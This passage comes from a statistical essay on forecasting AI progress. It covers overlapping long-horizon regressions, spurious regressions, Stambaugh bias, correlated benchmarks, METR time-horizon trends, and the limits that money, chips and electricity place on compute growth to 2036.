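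They propose rearranging the regression. Each month's change in the outcome normally appears in $J$ windows. The analyst can add up the predictor's values over the preceding $J$ months, rather than the monthly changes in the outcome, and relate that sum, suitably rescaled, to a single month's change. The slope is the same, but the outcomes no longer overlap. In the same simulation, the 99% intervals contained the true slope 98.8% of the time, though this fell to 93.3% when the predictor had some power.

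Britten-Jones and colleagues used data from 1982 to 2007 to test whether national stock markets that had outperformed the American market over ten years did worse over the next ten. The t-statistic was −7.32 with Newey-West standard errors, which would normally be considered conclusive, but only −0.50 in the rearranged regression.

Hjalmarsson proves in *Inference in Long-Horizon Regressions* that, for a very persistent predictor, the ordinary t-statistic can be corrected by dividing it by the square root of the number of periods in the window. In the variance formula above, the term in brackets equals $J^2$ when $\rho$ is 1, while the ordinary calculation ignores the overlap and uses $J$. The true standard error is therefore $\sqrt{J}$ times the reported one. If an analyst regressed ten-year growth in some AI outcome on monthly compute data and got a t-statistic of 10, the corrected value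 would be $10/\sqrt{120}$, or about 0.9.

Hjalmarsson's proof applies when the sample is large, the window is a small part of the record, and shocks to the predictor are unrelated to shocks to the outcome. In simulations with 100 and 500 observations, the correction worked well but became too cautious once the window exceeded about a tenth of the record. A ten-year window covers 60% of the compute record. Hjalmarsson also found that the power of such a test, its chance of detecting a real relationship, grows only with the length of the record relative to the window, so using weekly or daily data would not increase it.

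The condition about shocks is a problem for AI because good results attract investment. Erik Hjalmarsson and Tamás Kiss showed in *Long-Run Predictability Tests Are Even Worse Than You Thought* (2022) that when the predictor responds to the same shocks as the outcome, tests on long windows reject the null hypothesis too often, even if the predictor is not especially persistent. Analysts then need different critical values as well as a correct standard error.

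### Agreement between short and long forecasts

Boudoukh and colleagues showed that results over several return periods provide little separate evidence, although such results had made Fama and French's finding on dividend yields seem stronger. If a predictor is as persistent as the dividend yield, with an annual $\rho$ of 0.953, but has no real ability to predict returns, the estimated slopes for one-year and two-year returns are 99% correlated. The correlation is 94% for one and five years, and still above 87% for one and ten years.

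The correlation between the one-year and two-year slopes simplifies to $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, which depends only on persistence. Suppose share prices jump in a year when the dividend yield happens to be high. The yield was also high in the years just before, so several long windows pair the same jump with a high yield. This one coincidence therefore raises the two-year slope about twice as much as the one-year slope, and the five-year slope between four and five times as much.

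Boudoukh and colleagues compared the actual slopes for American stocks from 1926 to 2004 with the average from simulations in which the yield had no predictive power:

| Return period | Slope relative to the one-year slope, actual data | Same ratio, simulations without predictability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.96 | 1.93 |
| 3 years | 2.98 | 2.80 |
| 4 years | 3.53 | 3.59 |
| 5 years | 3.99 | 4.32 |

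The match means that the four longer regressions add very little to the first. It doesn't prove that dividend yields are useless, since a predictor with real power can produce much the same pattern. When Boudoukh and colleagues tested all five periods jointly, none of the standard predictors was significant at the 10% level in their simulations, but two newer ones, based on companies' total payouts to shareholders and on their share issues, were.

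Some of the checks on METR's trend reuse the data behind it. Kwa and colleagues found that growth from 2023 to 2025 agreed with growth from 2019 to 2025 to within 11%, and that 80% time horizons followed a similar trend to the 50% ones, though they were about a fifth as long. These are useful checks that the doubling time doesn't depend on the starting date or the required success rate. But the later period lies inside the longer one, and both success rates come from the same models attempting the same tasks. Analysts should therefore count these findings as one result that held under two changes of definition, rather than as three results.

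### How many observations METR's tests contain

METR's data also contains less evidence than the number of data points suggests. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if a model's repeated attempts at a task were independent, they would all have the same result about 60% of the time, but the actual figure is 83%. A model can usually either do a task or not, so repeated attempts add little evidence.

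The standard formula for $n$ equally correlated observations with correlation $r$ is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

If the correlation between attempts were 0.5, eight attempts would count as 1.8 independent ones. The tasks are also related, and families of similar tasks have one to 20 members, according to Barry's note for METR (2026). Nguyen and Fithian therefore calculated their confidence intervals from 79 families rather than 228 tasks.

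The models' estimated time horizons also share errors. If a task is easier than METR believes, every model that solves it gets too long a time horizon. Kwa points out in the note on limitations for METR (2026) that this makes comparisons between models somewhat more reliable than the separate error bars suggest, because part of the shared error cancels out. But testing a 27th model on the same tasks would do little to correct an error in the tasks.

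Error bars on a projected trend depend on which of these sources of error the analyst allows for. Kwa and colleagues resampled tasks and attempts while keeping the models fixed. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of coding agents, extends lines through METR's results to estimate when time horizons will reach a working day, week, month and year. Its ranges come from resampling the models instead, and doing so 10,000 times makes the percentiles smoother but adds no models. The study states that these ranges leave out uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks. Resampling individual models also treats them as independent draws, which they are not if several improved because of the same new training method.

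### Whether AI trends corroborate one another

Since no single AI series is long enough, forecasters often point to several that agree. Sarma and colleagues list this among the strengths of trend extrapolation, noting that "multiple independent trend lines", such as compute growth, benchmark results and time horizons, can support or contradict one another. How much their agreement strengthens a forecast depends on how independent the trends are.

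Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed data from the company Artificial Analysis's leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. The data covered 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning-effort setting) that all had scores on the same 12 benchmarks, which ranged from academic knowledge to paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu also used principal component analysis, which finds weighted combinations of the scores that account for as much of the variation as possible. The first combination accounted for 79.4% of the variation.

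Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives a way to turn such results into an effective number of dimensions:

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the variance that the $k$-th combination accounts for. $d_{\text{eff}}$ would equal the number of benchmarks if they were all unrelated, and 1 if they were all identical. It is about 1.6 for Zhu's twelve benchmarks and about 1.2 for Krakauer's own data, which cover five benchmarks and 19 models.

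*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result, with one factor accounting for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. But its scores also come from Artificial Analysis, so it adds little independent support for Zhu's result.

Benchmarks that measure the same ability well should correlate. But they may also correlate simply because newer models are better at everything, which is a problem for forecasters because the benchmarks are then all recording the same upward trend. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor ($R^2$ = 0.505). Removing the effect of release date from every score lowered that factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. However, the 95% interval for this drop of 14.9 points ran from −5.3 to 32.7, so data from 96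 configurations cannot show whether the drop is real. A strong common factor remained after the adjustment, so release date does not fully explain why the benchmarks correlate.

The benchmarks do contain some separate information. When Zhu predicted each economic benchmark from the others, using three factors instead of one average score raised the share of variance explained from 77% to 81%, although the advantage reversed with a different type of statistical model. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis whose author named the second component "Claudiness" because it reflects the strong coding and weak vision and mathematics typical of Claude models. Benchmarks about the physical world seem to overlap less. In *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026), the first component of 12 such benchmarks accounts for 55.2% of the variance, and general capability explains roughly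 half of the agreement between them. A forecaster checking a software trend would learn more from these benchmarks than from another coding test.

Krakauer gives several reasons why AI models are not like people taking an intelligence test. Developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, train models on overlapping collections of internet text, and know which benchmarks the models will be tested on. The agreement may also depend on the period. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer says that four models are far too few to establish a change. If the change is real, the close agreement belonged to a period when laboratories were improving their models in much the same way, and it may not last through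 the next change of method.

For a ten-year forecast, shared causes matter even more than shared test questions. Suppose each trend line's error in predicting future growth has a common part with standard deviation $s_c$ and a part of its own with standard deviation $s_o$. The average of $k$ lines then has an error with standard deviation

$$\sqrt{s_c^2 + \frac{s_o^2}{k}}$$

If the common part of the error and the part that averages out are each 0.3 doublings a year, one trend line has a typical error of 0.42, the average of ten lines has an error of 0.31, and no number of lines can bring it below 0.30. Faults in particular benchmarks belong to the part that averages out, so agreement among many benchmarks is good evidence that AI has been improving quickly. A slowdown in compute growth belongs to the common part, because all the lines rose while training compute was growing four- to sixfold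 a year, and they could all bend together if that growth stopped.

Investment is not independent evidence for the forecasts either. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies investing most in AI are often the ones making the boldest predictions about it, so the forecasts and the spending reinforce each other.

### Records depend on earlier records

Most frontier trends leave out the majority of models. Poleg, in *The Task Horizon*, plots METR's results for 26 models as a running maximum, a line that rises whenever a model sets a record and otherwise stays flat. In symbols, if $y_t$ is the result of the model released at time $t$, the frontier is

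$$m_t = \max(m_{t-1},\, y_t)$$

This is a reasonable choice if the question is what the best available model can do. But a running maximum can never fall, so some upward movement is guaranteed. If 28 models came out in random order, with no progress at all, the first would certainly set a record, the second would have a one in two chance of setting one, the third one in three, and so on. The expected number of records is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28, or about 3.9. According to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), METR labelled 15 of the 28 models it had tested by then as state of the art. That is far more than chance would produce, which is further evidence that the growth was real.

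Keeping only record-setting models makes the growth look smoother than it was. In an invented example, eight models released at equal intervals have results of 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 4, 7 and 5 on a logarithmic scale. A line through all eight has an R² of 0.53 and a slope of 0.56 doublings per interval. Only the first, second, fourth and seventh models set records, and a line through those four has an R² of 0.87 and a slope of 0.88. The fit improves because the excluded models were the ones that fell below the record. METR's R² of 0.98 for its state-of-the-art models comes from models selected this way, so it doesn't measure how predictable the next release will be.

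Errors in a running maximum also persist. A model is more likely to set a record if METR happens to overestimate its time horizon, and later models then stay off the frontier line until one of them beats that estimate. If Claude Opus 4.6's true time horizon were eight hours instead of the estimated 12, a later model correctly measured at 11 hours would be a real advance but would not appear on the line. Neighbouring points on the line are therefore related through measurement error as well as shared methods.

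Keeping only record-setting results leaves few data points. Krakauer fitted three types of growth curve to the running maximum score on each of five benchmarks, with seven to ten points per benchmark. Two of the curve types had four adjustable parameters.

The analyst making the 2036 forecast can reduce these problems by also fitting a line to every major release from the leading laboratories, including those that set no record. For the error bars, leaving out one whole laboratory or year at a time is better than resampling single models. If dropping a laboratory or year changes the estimated doubling time much more than dropping the same number of randomly chosen models, the models are not independent and the usual error bars are too narrow.

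## Checking predictors that rise together with the outcome

Corrected error bars do not protect a forecaster from a predictor that is unrelated to the outcome. Two quantities that both rise or both fall for decades will look closely related even if neither affects the other, a result economists call a spurious regression. *A Simple Test for Spurious Regressions* (Noriega and Ventosa-Santaulària, 2011) re-examines one of the oldest examples, which the statistician Udny Yule published in 1926. Between 1866 and 1911, the share of English marriages held in the Church of England had a correlation above 0.95 with the death rate.

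### How unrelated series come to fit

Suppose that, on average, the computing used to train a country's largest AI model doubles twice a year and the audience of a gardening podcast doubles once a year. The invented values below are base-2 logarithms, so a rise of 1 is a doubling.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 8 | 10.5 | 13 | 14.5 | 16 |
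| Podcast audience | 0 | 1.3 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 5.3 | 6 | 6.7 | 8 |

A regression of the podcast's audience on compute has an R² of 0.99 and a t-statistic of 25. The slope is 0.49, so each doubling of compute seems to add half a doubling of listeners. But the yearly changes in the two series have a correlation of exactly zero, so the audience grew no faster in years when compute grew faster. The slope is just the approximate ratio of the two average growth rates. The calendar year predicts the audience slightly better than compute does, and the slope on compute is zero in a regression that includes both.

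Longer records make this worse. Whelan (2011), in *Spurious Regressions and Cointegration*, simulated pairs of unrelated random walks with drift over 500 periods. In each period, a series moved by a fixed step (0.2 for one series and 0.1 for the other) plus an unpredictable shock with a permanent effect. The estimated slopes averaged 2.00, the ratio of the steps, and the t-statistics averaged 233.

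Series without a built-in trend can also appear related when they aren't. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks with no drift, each 50 points long. The usual test gave a significant result for about three-quarters of the pairs. The absolute value of the t-statistic averaged 4.5, when it should have been about 0.8, and they calculated that the cutoff for significance would need to be 11.2 instead of 2. With five unrelated predictors in the regression, the result was falsely significant 96% of the time.

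A random walk that happens to rise for a while has no tendency to fall back, so the errors around the fitted line come in long runs, which the usual standard error doesn't account for. Peter Phillips worked out the theory in 1986, and *Spurious Regression* (Ventosa-Santaulària, 2009) reviews it and later extensions. For two unrelated random walks, the t-statistic grows with the square root of the number of observations, and R² does not shrink towards zero. If both series also have a drift, the t-statistic grows in proportion to the number of observations, and R² approaches 1. The Newey-West correction helps only a little. In the paper's simulations of driftless random walks with 200 observations, it lowered the rate of false findings from 83% to 67%.

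Granger and Newbold recommended checking the Durbin-Watson statistic, which is near 2 when successive misses are unrelated and near 0 when they are very similar. In their simulations with one predictor it averaged 0.32, a clear warning. In the podcast example it is 1.9, which gives no sign of a problem. With nine observations, an analyst can't rely on the misses to detect the problem.

### What METR's R² of 0.98 shows

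METR's trend line has only the release date as a predictor, so it does not imply that one rising quantity drives another. According to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, METR interprets the R² of 0.98 as strong evidence that frontier capabilities grow exponentially. The R² does show that a straight line fits the data well on a logarithmic scale over this period. In *Spurious Regression Unmasked*, Phillips defends such regressions, arguing that a function of time can validly represent the path of a series even if the series is a random walk.

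For a forecast, the important question is whether departures from the line are temporary, and R² says very little about that. Suppose the logarithm of the time horizon is a random walk with drift that rises by $\mu$ doublings a year on average, with yearly shocks of standard deviation $\sigma$. Over $n$ years, steady growth produces a variance of about $\mu^2n^2/12$, while the random walk's departures from its own best-fitting line have a variance of about $\sigma^2n/15$. Dividing the second by the first gives

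$$1-R^2 \approx \frac{0.8}{n}\left(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2$$

A doubling time of 212 days means that $\mu$ is 1.72 doublings per year. With seven years of data, we would expect an R² of 0.98 if $\sigma$ were about 0.7 doublings. Growth could then easily be one doubling in one year and 2.4 in another, with no tendency to return to the old line afterwards. A fixed line with temporary misses of about half a doubling would give the same R². The two processes look alike over seven years, but in the first the shocks keep accumulating over the next ten years.

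The R² also gives no information about causes. If training compute had grown at a constant rate, its logarithm would be a straight-line function of the date, and replacing the date with that logarithm would leave the R² at 0.98. The logarithm of the podcast's audience would give the same R² if the audience had also grown at a constant rate. An analyst who regresses time horizons on compute and gets a fit this good has learned almost nothing beyond what the dates already showed.

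### Persistent predictors of returns

Ferson, Sarkissian and Simin (2002), in *Spurious Regressions in Financial Economics?*, showed that regressions of stock returns can be spurious if the returns investors expect change slowly, even though actual returns jump around from month to month instead of drifting. They simulated returns as a slow-moving expected return plus a large amount of noise. The simulated analyst could not see the expected return and used an unrelated, equally persistent predictor instead.

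The estimated slopes averaged close to zero, as they should, but the standard errors were too small. In one plausible case, expected returns accounted for 10% of the variation in returns, both series had a monthly autocorrelation of 0.98, and there were 824 months of data. A valid 5% test would then require a t-statistic of 3.6. When Ferson and colleagues applied such thresholds to earlier studies, seven of the 17 statistics previously counted as significant no longer were. The bias was sometimes larger in longer samples.

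If expected returns are constant, the bias disappears, no matter how persistent the predictor is. The results therefore do not overturn the evidence that expected returns vary, but they make it much harder to tell which variable tracks the variation. Searching through many candidates makes this harder still, because the most persistent ones are the most likely to appear predictive. *Pseudo-Predictability in Conditional Asset Pricing Tests*, a later paper, tests whether the weather, sunspots and the positions of the stars explain the performance of stock market anomalies, and reports that real variables with "significant power" are far too easy to find.

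AI growth rates may change slowly in the same way. Anything else that started growing faster around April 2024, when the ECI accelerated, will seem to explain the acceleration, whether it is spending on data centres, the number of AI researchers or the use of reasoning models. Studying yearly growth instead of levels does not solve this problem, because a single shift in 2024 provides only one instance of the two speeding up together, however many months of data lie on either side of it.

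### Stambaugh's small-sample bias

In the simulated stock returns, the slope was right on average and only the standard error was wrong. But the slope itself is biased when shocks to the outcome also move the predictor. Stambaugh points out in *Predictive Regressions* that this happens with the dividend yield. A jump in share prices raises the return and lowers the yield at the same time.

Let $r$ be the outcome and $x$ the predictor:

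$$r_{t+1}=\alpha+\beta x_t+u_{t+1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\theta+\rho x_t+v_{t+1}$$

The shocks $u$ and $v$ have covariance $\sigma_{uv}$, and $v$ has variance $\sigma_v^2$. Split the outcome's shock into a part that moves with the predictor's shock and a remainder $e$ that is unrelated to it:

$$u_{t+1}=\gamma v_{t+1}+e_{t+1},\qquad \gamma=\frac{\sigma_{uv}}{\sigma_v^2}$$

Ordinary least squares gives estimates $b$ of $\beta$ and $\hat\rho$ of $\rho$, with errors

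$$b-\beta=\frac{\sum(x_t-\bar x)u_{t+1}}{\sum(x_t-\bar x)^2},\qquad \hat\rho-\rho=\frac{\sum(x_t-\bar x)v_{t+1}}{\sum(x_t-\bar x)^2}$$

Substituting the split into the first expression gives

$$b-\beta=\gamma(\hat\rho-\rho)+\frac{\sum(x_t-\bar x)e_{t+1}}{\sum(x_t-\bar x)^2}$$

If $e$ is independent of the predictor's whole path, the last term averages zero, so the bias in $b$ is $\gamma$ times the bias in $\hat\rho$.

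To find the bias in $\hat\rho$, start with its numerator. The value $x_t$ comes before the shock $v_{t+1}$, so their product averages zero. But the sample mean $\bar x$ includes values from after the shock. A shock of size $v$ raises later values of $x$ by a total of about $v/(1-\rho)$, and so raises the mean by about $v/[(1-\rho)T]$, where $T$ is the number of observations. Summed over the sample, this makes the numerator average about $-\sigma_v^2/(1-\rho)$. The denominator is about $T\sigma_v^2/(1-\rho^2)$, and the ratio is $-(1+\rho)/T$. The numerator and denominator are also correlated, which adds about $-2\rho/T$. The total is $-(1+3\rho)/T$, an approximation that Maurice Kendall derived in 1954. Hence

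$$E[b-\beta]\approx-\frac{\sigma_{uv}}{\sigma_v^2}\,\frac{1+3\rho}{T}$$

*Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions* (Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson, 2020) gives the inputs for the American dividend-price ratio from 1947 to 2009: 732 months, $\sigma_{uv}=-0.00178$, $\sigma_v=0.043$ and $\rho=0.9996$. With these inputs, $\gamma$ is −0.96 and $(1+3\rho)/T$ is 0.0055, so the bias is +0.0053. Even if the ratio had no predictive power, the estimated slope for one-month returns would average 0.0053.

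That is a small number, but the bias grows with the length of the return. For overlapping windows of $J$ months, they derive

$$E[b_J-\beta_J]\approx-\frac{\sigma_{uv}}{\sigma_v^2}\,\frac{1}{T}\left[J(1+\rho)+2\rho\,\frac{1-\rho^J}{1-\rho}\right]$$

For five-year returns, $J$ is 60 and the bias is 0.31. With that bias, a 10% higher dividend-price ratio would seem to predict a five-year return about three percentage points higher, even if the ratio had no predictive power. After subtracting the bias, Boudoukh and colleagues found small estimated effects for every return period up to five years. The bias was larger with overlapping windows than with separate ones, even though overlapping windows provided many more data points.

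### Tests for persistent predictors

An analyst who knew $\rho$ and the other parameters of the predictor's equation could calculate each shock $v_{t+1}$, subtract $\gamma v_{t+1}$ from the outcome, and test whether $x_t$ predicted what was left. But a slightly wrong $\rho$ brings back part of the bias, and a sample of ordinary length is too short to estimate $\rho$ precisely enough.

Campbell and Yogo (2003), in *Efficient Tests of Stock Return Predictability*, developed a preliminary test that shows when the ordinary t-test is misleading, and a corrected test to replace it. Hjalmarsson explains that the analyst runs the corrected test for each value in a plausible range of $\rho$ and accepts the least favourable result. In the journal version, Campbell and Yogo (2006) found that the ordinary t-test was invalid for the dividend-price ratio and the smoothed earnings-price ratio, but they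 still found some predictability with the corrected test.

The method works for a single, highly persistent predictor. Kostakis, Magdalinos and Stamatogiannis (2022), in *Taking Stock of Long-Horizon Predictability Tests*, note that tests of this type can become invalid if the predictor is less persistent than the theory requires, and that they generally cannot handle several predictors together. The alternative that Kostakis and colleagues use, called IVX, replaces the predictor in part of the calculation with a less persistent version of itself:

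$$z_t=\phi z_{t-1}+(x_t-x_{t-1})$$

The analyst chooses $\phi$ slightly below 1, so the persistence of $z$ is known even though that of $x$ is not. The slope estimate is the covariance of $z_t$ with the next outcome, divided by the covariance of $z_t$ with $x_t$. In large samples, the resulting test follows a standard distribution whether the predictor is a random walk, settles quickly to an average, or lies somewhere between. The test also allows several predictors. *Transformed regression-based long-horizon predictability tests* (Demetrescu, Rodrigues and Taylor, 2022) reports that the test is less likely to detect a real effect when the predictor is strongly persistent.

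With this test, Kostakis and colleagues found that some variables predicted monthly American stock market returns, including the earnings-price ratio and the Treasury bill rate. The evidence weakened as the forecast horizon grew and disappeared in annual data. Valid tests also lose power at longer horizons, so the weaker results do not prove that returns are unpredictable over the long run.

AI analysts can't apply these tests directly to frontier models. The equations behind the tests describe predictors without a steady upward trend, and the theory requires far more observations than the seven systems for which Costa found both a compute estimate and a METR result. The tests are more useful for showing what data a convincing claim about compute or investment would need.

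### When good results attract investment

Unexpected changes in AI capability probably also affect the variables used to predict it. A model that does unexpectedly well attracts customers and investors, and their money buys computing for the next models. For example, the largest rises in AI spending came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Investors also try to anticipate results. If they correctly expect a breakthrough, spending will rise before it happens and will appear to have caused it.

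Suppose, for example, that compute growth has no effect on capability growth, but each shock to capability growth adds half its size to compute growth in the same year. Suppose also that compute growth has independent shocks as large as those to capability growth, and that 80% of any departure of compute growth from its average carries over to the next year. In a large sample, regressing capability growth on compute growth in the same year gives a slope of 0.14, entirely because of the feedback from capability to compute.

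Using the previous year's compute growth removes that error but introduces Stambaugh's bias. Here $\gamma$ is 0.5/1.25, or 0.4, so with 15 years of data the bias is −0.4 × 3.4/15, or about −0.09. It has the opposite sign from the bias in the stock market because good news raises compute growth but lowers the dividend yield. The feedback therefore tends to make compute look more important than it is in a same-year comparison and less important than it is in a lagged one. The typical random error in the lagged slope is about 0.14, which is larger than the lagged bias.

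Investment can still be a good leading indicator despite feedback. If investors foresee progress well, their spending can predict it even if the spending contributes little to it. But such a forecast relies on investors staying as well informed as they were, and it cannot show what would happen if a government or a financial crisis cut spending for reasons unrelated to expected progress.

### Why compute, research effort and time are hard to separate

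Let $y$ be the logarithm of capability, $C$ that of training compute and $R$ that of research effort, with $t$ standing for everything else that improves from year to year:

$$y_t=a\,C_t+b\,R_t+d\,t+\text{constant}$$

If compute and research effort grow at steady rates $g_C$ and $g_R$, then

$$y_t=(a\,g_C+b\,g_R+d)\,t+\text{constant}$$

We can estimate the sum in brackets from the data, but not its parts. For METR's measure, the sum is 1.72 doublings a year. Suppose training compute grew fivefold a year, or 2.32 doublings, which is within the range of estimates for frontier models. Then all the accounts of the past in the table fit the data equally well. The last column shows the prediction from each account for the next ten years if compute growth slows to one doubling a year and everything else continues as before.

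| Source of past growth | Effect of doubling compute | Growth in ten years after the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 0.74 doublings | 7.4 doublings (about 170-fold) |
| Half compute, half other causes | 0.37 doublings | 12.3 doublings (about 5,000-fold) |
| Other causes alone | None | 17.2 doublings (about 150,000-fold) |

If compute kept growing fivefold a year, all three would predict 17.2 doublings. A forecaster needs to know the split only if at least one input stops growing at its past rate. The second and third rows may also be too optimistic about a slowdown. Researchers need money and computing for their experiments, so a fall in investment could reduce research effort at the same time.

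Real inputs do not grow perfectly steadily, so a regression can in principle separate their effects, with a precision that depends on how much the inputs depart from a common trend. If the logarithm of compute has a correlation of 0.99 with the release date, including both multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50. An analyst would need about 50 times as many models to recover the lost precision. Frontier releases are particularly unhelpful because nearly all used a large amount of compute for their date.

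Costa fitted a line through the seven systems with both measurements but treats it only as a description. The smooth relationship is not enough to tell whether the gains came from compute, better algorithms, data, more computation while the model answers, or changes in the test procedure. Smaller models would help separate compute from time, since two models from the same month can differ greatly in compute. Running METR's tests on some of the open-weight systems in Costa's record would probably help more with this than adding the next few frontier models.

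### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to regress changes in the outcome on changes in the predictor. Granger and Newbold found that this lowered the rate of false findings for pairs of random walks from 76% to 8%, close to the intended 5%. They also describe a study that predicted British consumption from 1947 to 1962 using the money supply and "autonomous" spending, such as government spending. The adjusted R² was 0.99 when the regression used levels and −0.03 when it used changes.

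Measurement error limits the value of regressing yearly changes in AI data. Suppose yearly compute growth has a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, and each compute estimate has an independent error of the same size. Each change contains the errors from two estimates, so the error variance is twice the real variance, and the estimated effect shrinks to a third of its true size. The same errors would barely matter in a regression on levels, where compute grows by 20 or 30 doublings. A weak result in changes may therefore reflect poor data rather than a false relationship. Changes also miss effects that take longer than a year to appear. Granger and Newbold suggested fitting the regression in both levels and changes and interpreting the results together.

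Noriega and Ventosa-Santaulària propose removing a straight-line trend from each series, then testing whether what remains is related. The analyst divides the t-statistic by the square root of the number of observations and compares the result with 0.92, so 25 observations require an ordinary t-statistic of 4.6. Yule's marriages and deaths fail the test. However, the method is designed to detect a permanent link and cannot reliably detect influence between two series that still drift apart.

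Such a permanent link is called cointegration. Two drifting series are cointegrated if some combination, $y_t-\beta x_t$, keeps returning to a stable level. A regression on levels is then appropriate, and Whelan shows that its estimated slope approaches the true one unusually fast as the data accumulate. To test for cointegration, the analyst regresses one series on the other and checks whether the residuals tend to return to zero. Because least squares chooses the line that makes the residuals small, they look more stable than they are, so the test needs a stricter threshold, a t-statistic of about −3.4 in large samples.

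AI records are much too short for a cointegration test. If a fifth of each miss disappeared every year, the test statistic would typically take about 100 years to reach −3.4, by a rough calculation, and quarterly data would not shorten that time. Changes in growth rates can also mislead the standard test. Ventosa-Santaulària reports that it can find cointegration between unrelated series whose trends have breaks. There is also little reason to expect a stable relationship between capability and compute alone, because the same compute produces more capability every year if algorithms improve.

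Controlled training runs avoid most of these problems. A laboratory can train several models with the same method and data but different amounts of compute, so the date and investors' enthusiasm don't affect the comparison. Researchers have fitted many scaling laws this way. Costa cites Pythia, a suite of language models with many saved checkpoints and a fixed order of training data, as an example of what frontier releases lack. To separate the effects of compute and algorithms, the laboratory could train models with an old and a new method, each at low and high compute. If the new method helps much more at high compute, past progress can't be divided uniquely between compute and algorithms, because part of the gain required both.

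These experiments are expensive near the frontier, so researchers usually run them at a smaller scale and must assume that the results carry over. The experiments can show how a tenfold increase in compute affects a model, but not how much compute will be available in the future or whether anyone will pay for such an increase.

### Which claims about AI survive

This problem does not affect the claim that AI capability has grown quickly since 2019, because that claim does not depend on any predictor. The claim that more compute improves a model trained by a given method is also secure within the range tested, because researchers varied the compute themselves in experiments.

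Estimates of how much compute contributes to the overall trend are much weaker when they rely on frontier releases. A close fit between compute and benchmark scores, or between investment and the ECI, cannot show that "half of AI progress comes from compute" or how much a slowdown in spending would delay a particular capability. Those claims require experiments, or a good sample of models whose compute differs widely at the same date.

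The 2036 forecast assumes that the inputs will keep growing together, although it does not attribute AI's improvement to any one of them. METR's data include no period in which AI kept improving after training compute stopped growing. The analyst should state this assumption in the forecast and add a separate estimate for the case where compute growth slows.

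## Following the chain from investment and compute to capability

Estimating what happens if compute growth slows requires tracing each link from investment to capability, not just a date and a slope. Money buys compute, compute lowers loss, lower loss raises benchmark scores, and high scores are supposed to mean that a model can do useful work. Researchers have measured every link, but none over a range as wide as a ten-year forecast requires.

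### From money to compute

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that they would spend $725 billion that year, up 77%. The AI computing capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to the Epoch AI figures cited earlier. Dividing 2.5 by 1.77 gives 1.41, so each dollar seems to buy about 40% more computing than it did a year earlier. This estimate is rough because the two sources cover different companies, some of the spending isn't on AI, and the data cover only about two years.

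The four companies' spending can't grow by 77% a year for ten years. If world output, now roughly $120 trillion a year, grows by 5% a year in dollar terms, their spending would reach about 5% of it in 2030 and exceed it in 2036, the year of the forecast. There are already signs of strain. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more cash than their businesses brought in.

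A forecast of the form "if compute keeps growing, AI will be able to do X" has no date without a forecast of compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it multiplies by about a million in ten years; if it grows fivefold, by nearly ten million. If a large training run today uses roughly $10^{27}$ operations, the largest run in 2036 would use $10^{33}$ to $10^{34}$ at these rates.

Some of the past growth in training compute came from the largest run using a rising share of the world's AI computing capacity, and that share can't exceed 100%. If the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year while total capacity grows 2.5-fold, its share rises 1.8-fold a year. Starting from 1%, the share would reach 100% in just under eight years.

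Electricity sets another limit. By a rough calculation, a run of $10^{27}$ operations uses about half a terawatt-hour on current chips. Even if chips did 40% more work per unit of energy every year, a 2036 run on the old trend would need between 0.6 and 6 times the electricity the world now generates in a year. The International Energy Agency projects that all data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of current world generation. Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026 that the agency expects slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to hold back growth.

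The best-known study of these limits covers only a few years. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 power supplies would allow a training run of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations, and chip production would allow one of about $9 \times 10^{29}$. Fourfold annual growth from $10^{27}$ would reach roughly the first figure in 2030, so the trend may well last until then. The run this trend implies for 2036 would be at least 5,000 times larger than the one they judged feasible by 2030.

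Companies may also restrict compute for safety reasons, though this need not reduce the total. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes new security rules in August for experiments with its Astra model. Compute allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2% in a week, but researchers allocated more to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

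### From compute to loss

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first widely used scaling laws for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Loss fell as compute $C$ grew, in proportion to about $C^{-0.05}$, and some of their trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. They concluded that a laboratory with more compute should use most of it for a larger model rather than for more text.

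Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and fitted

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

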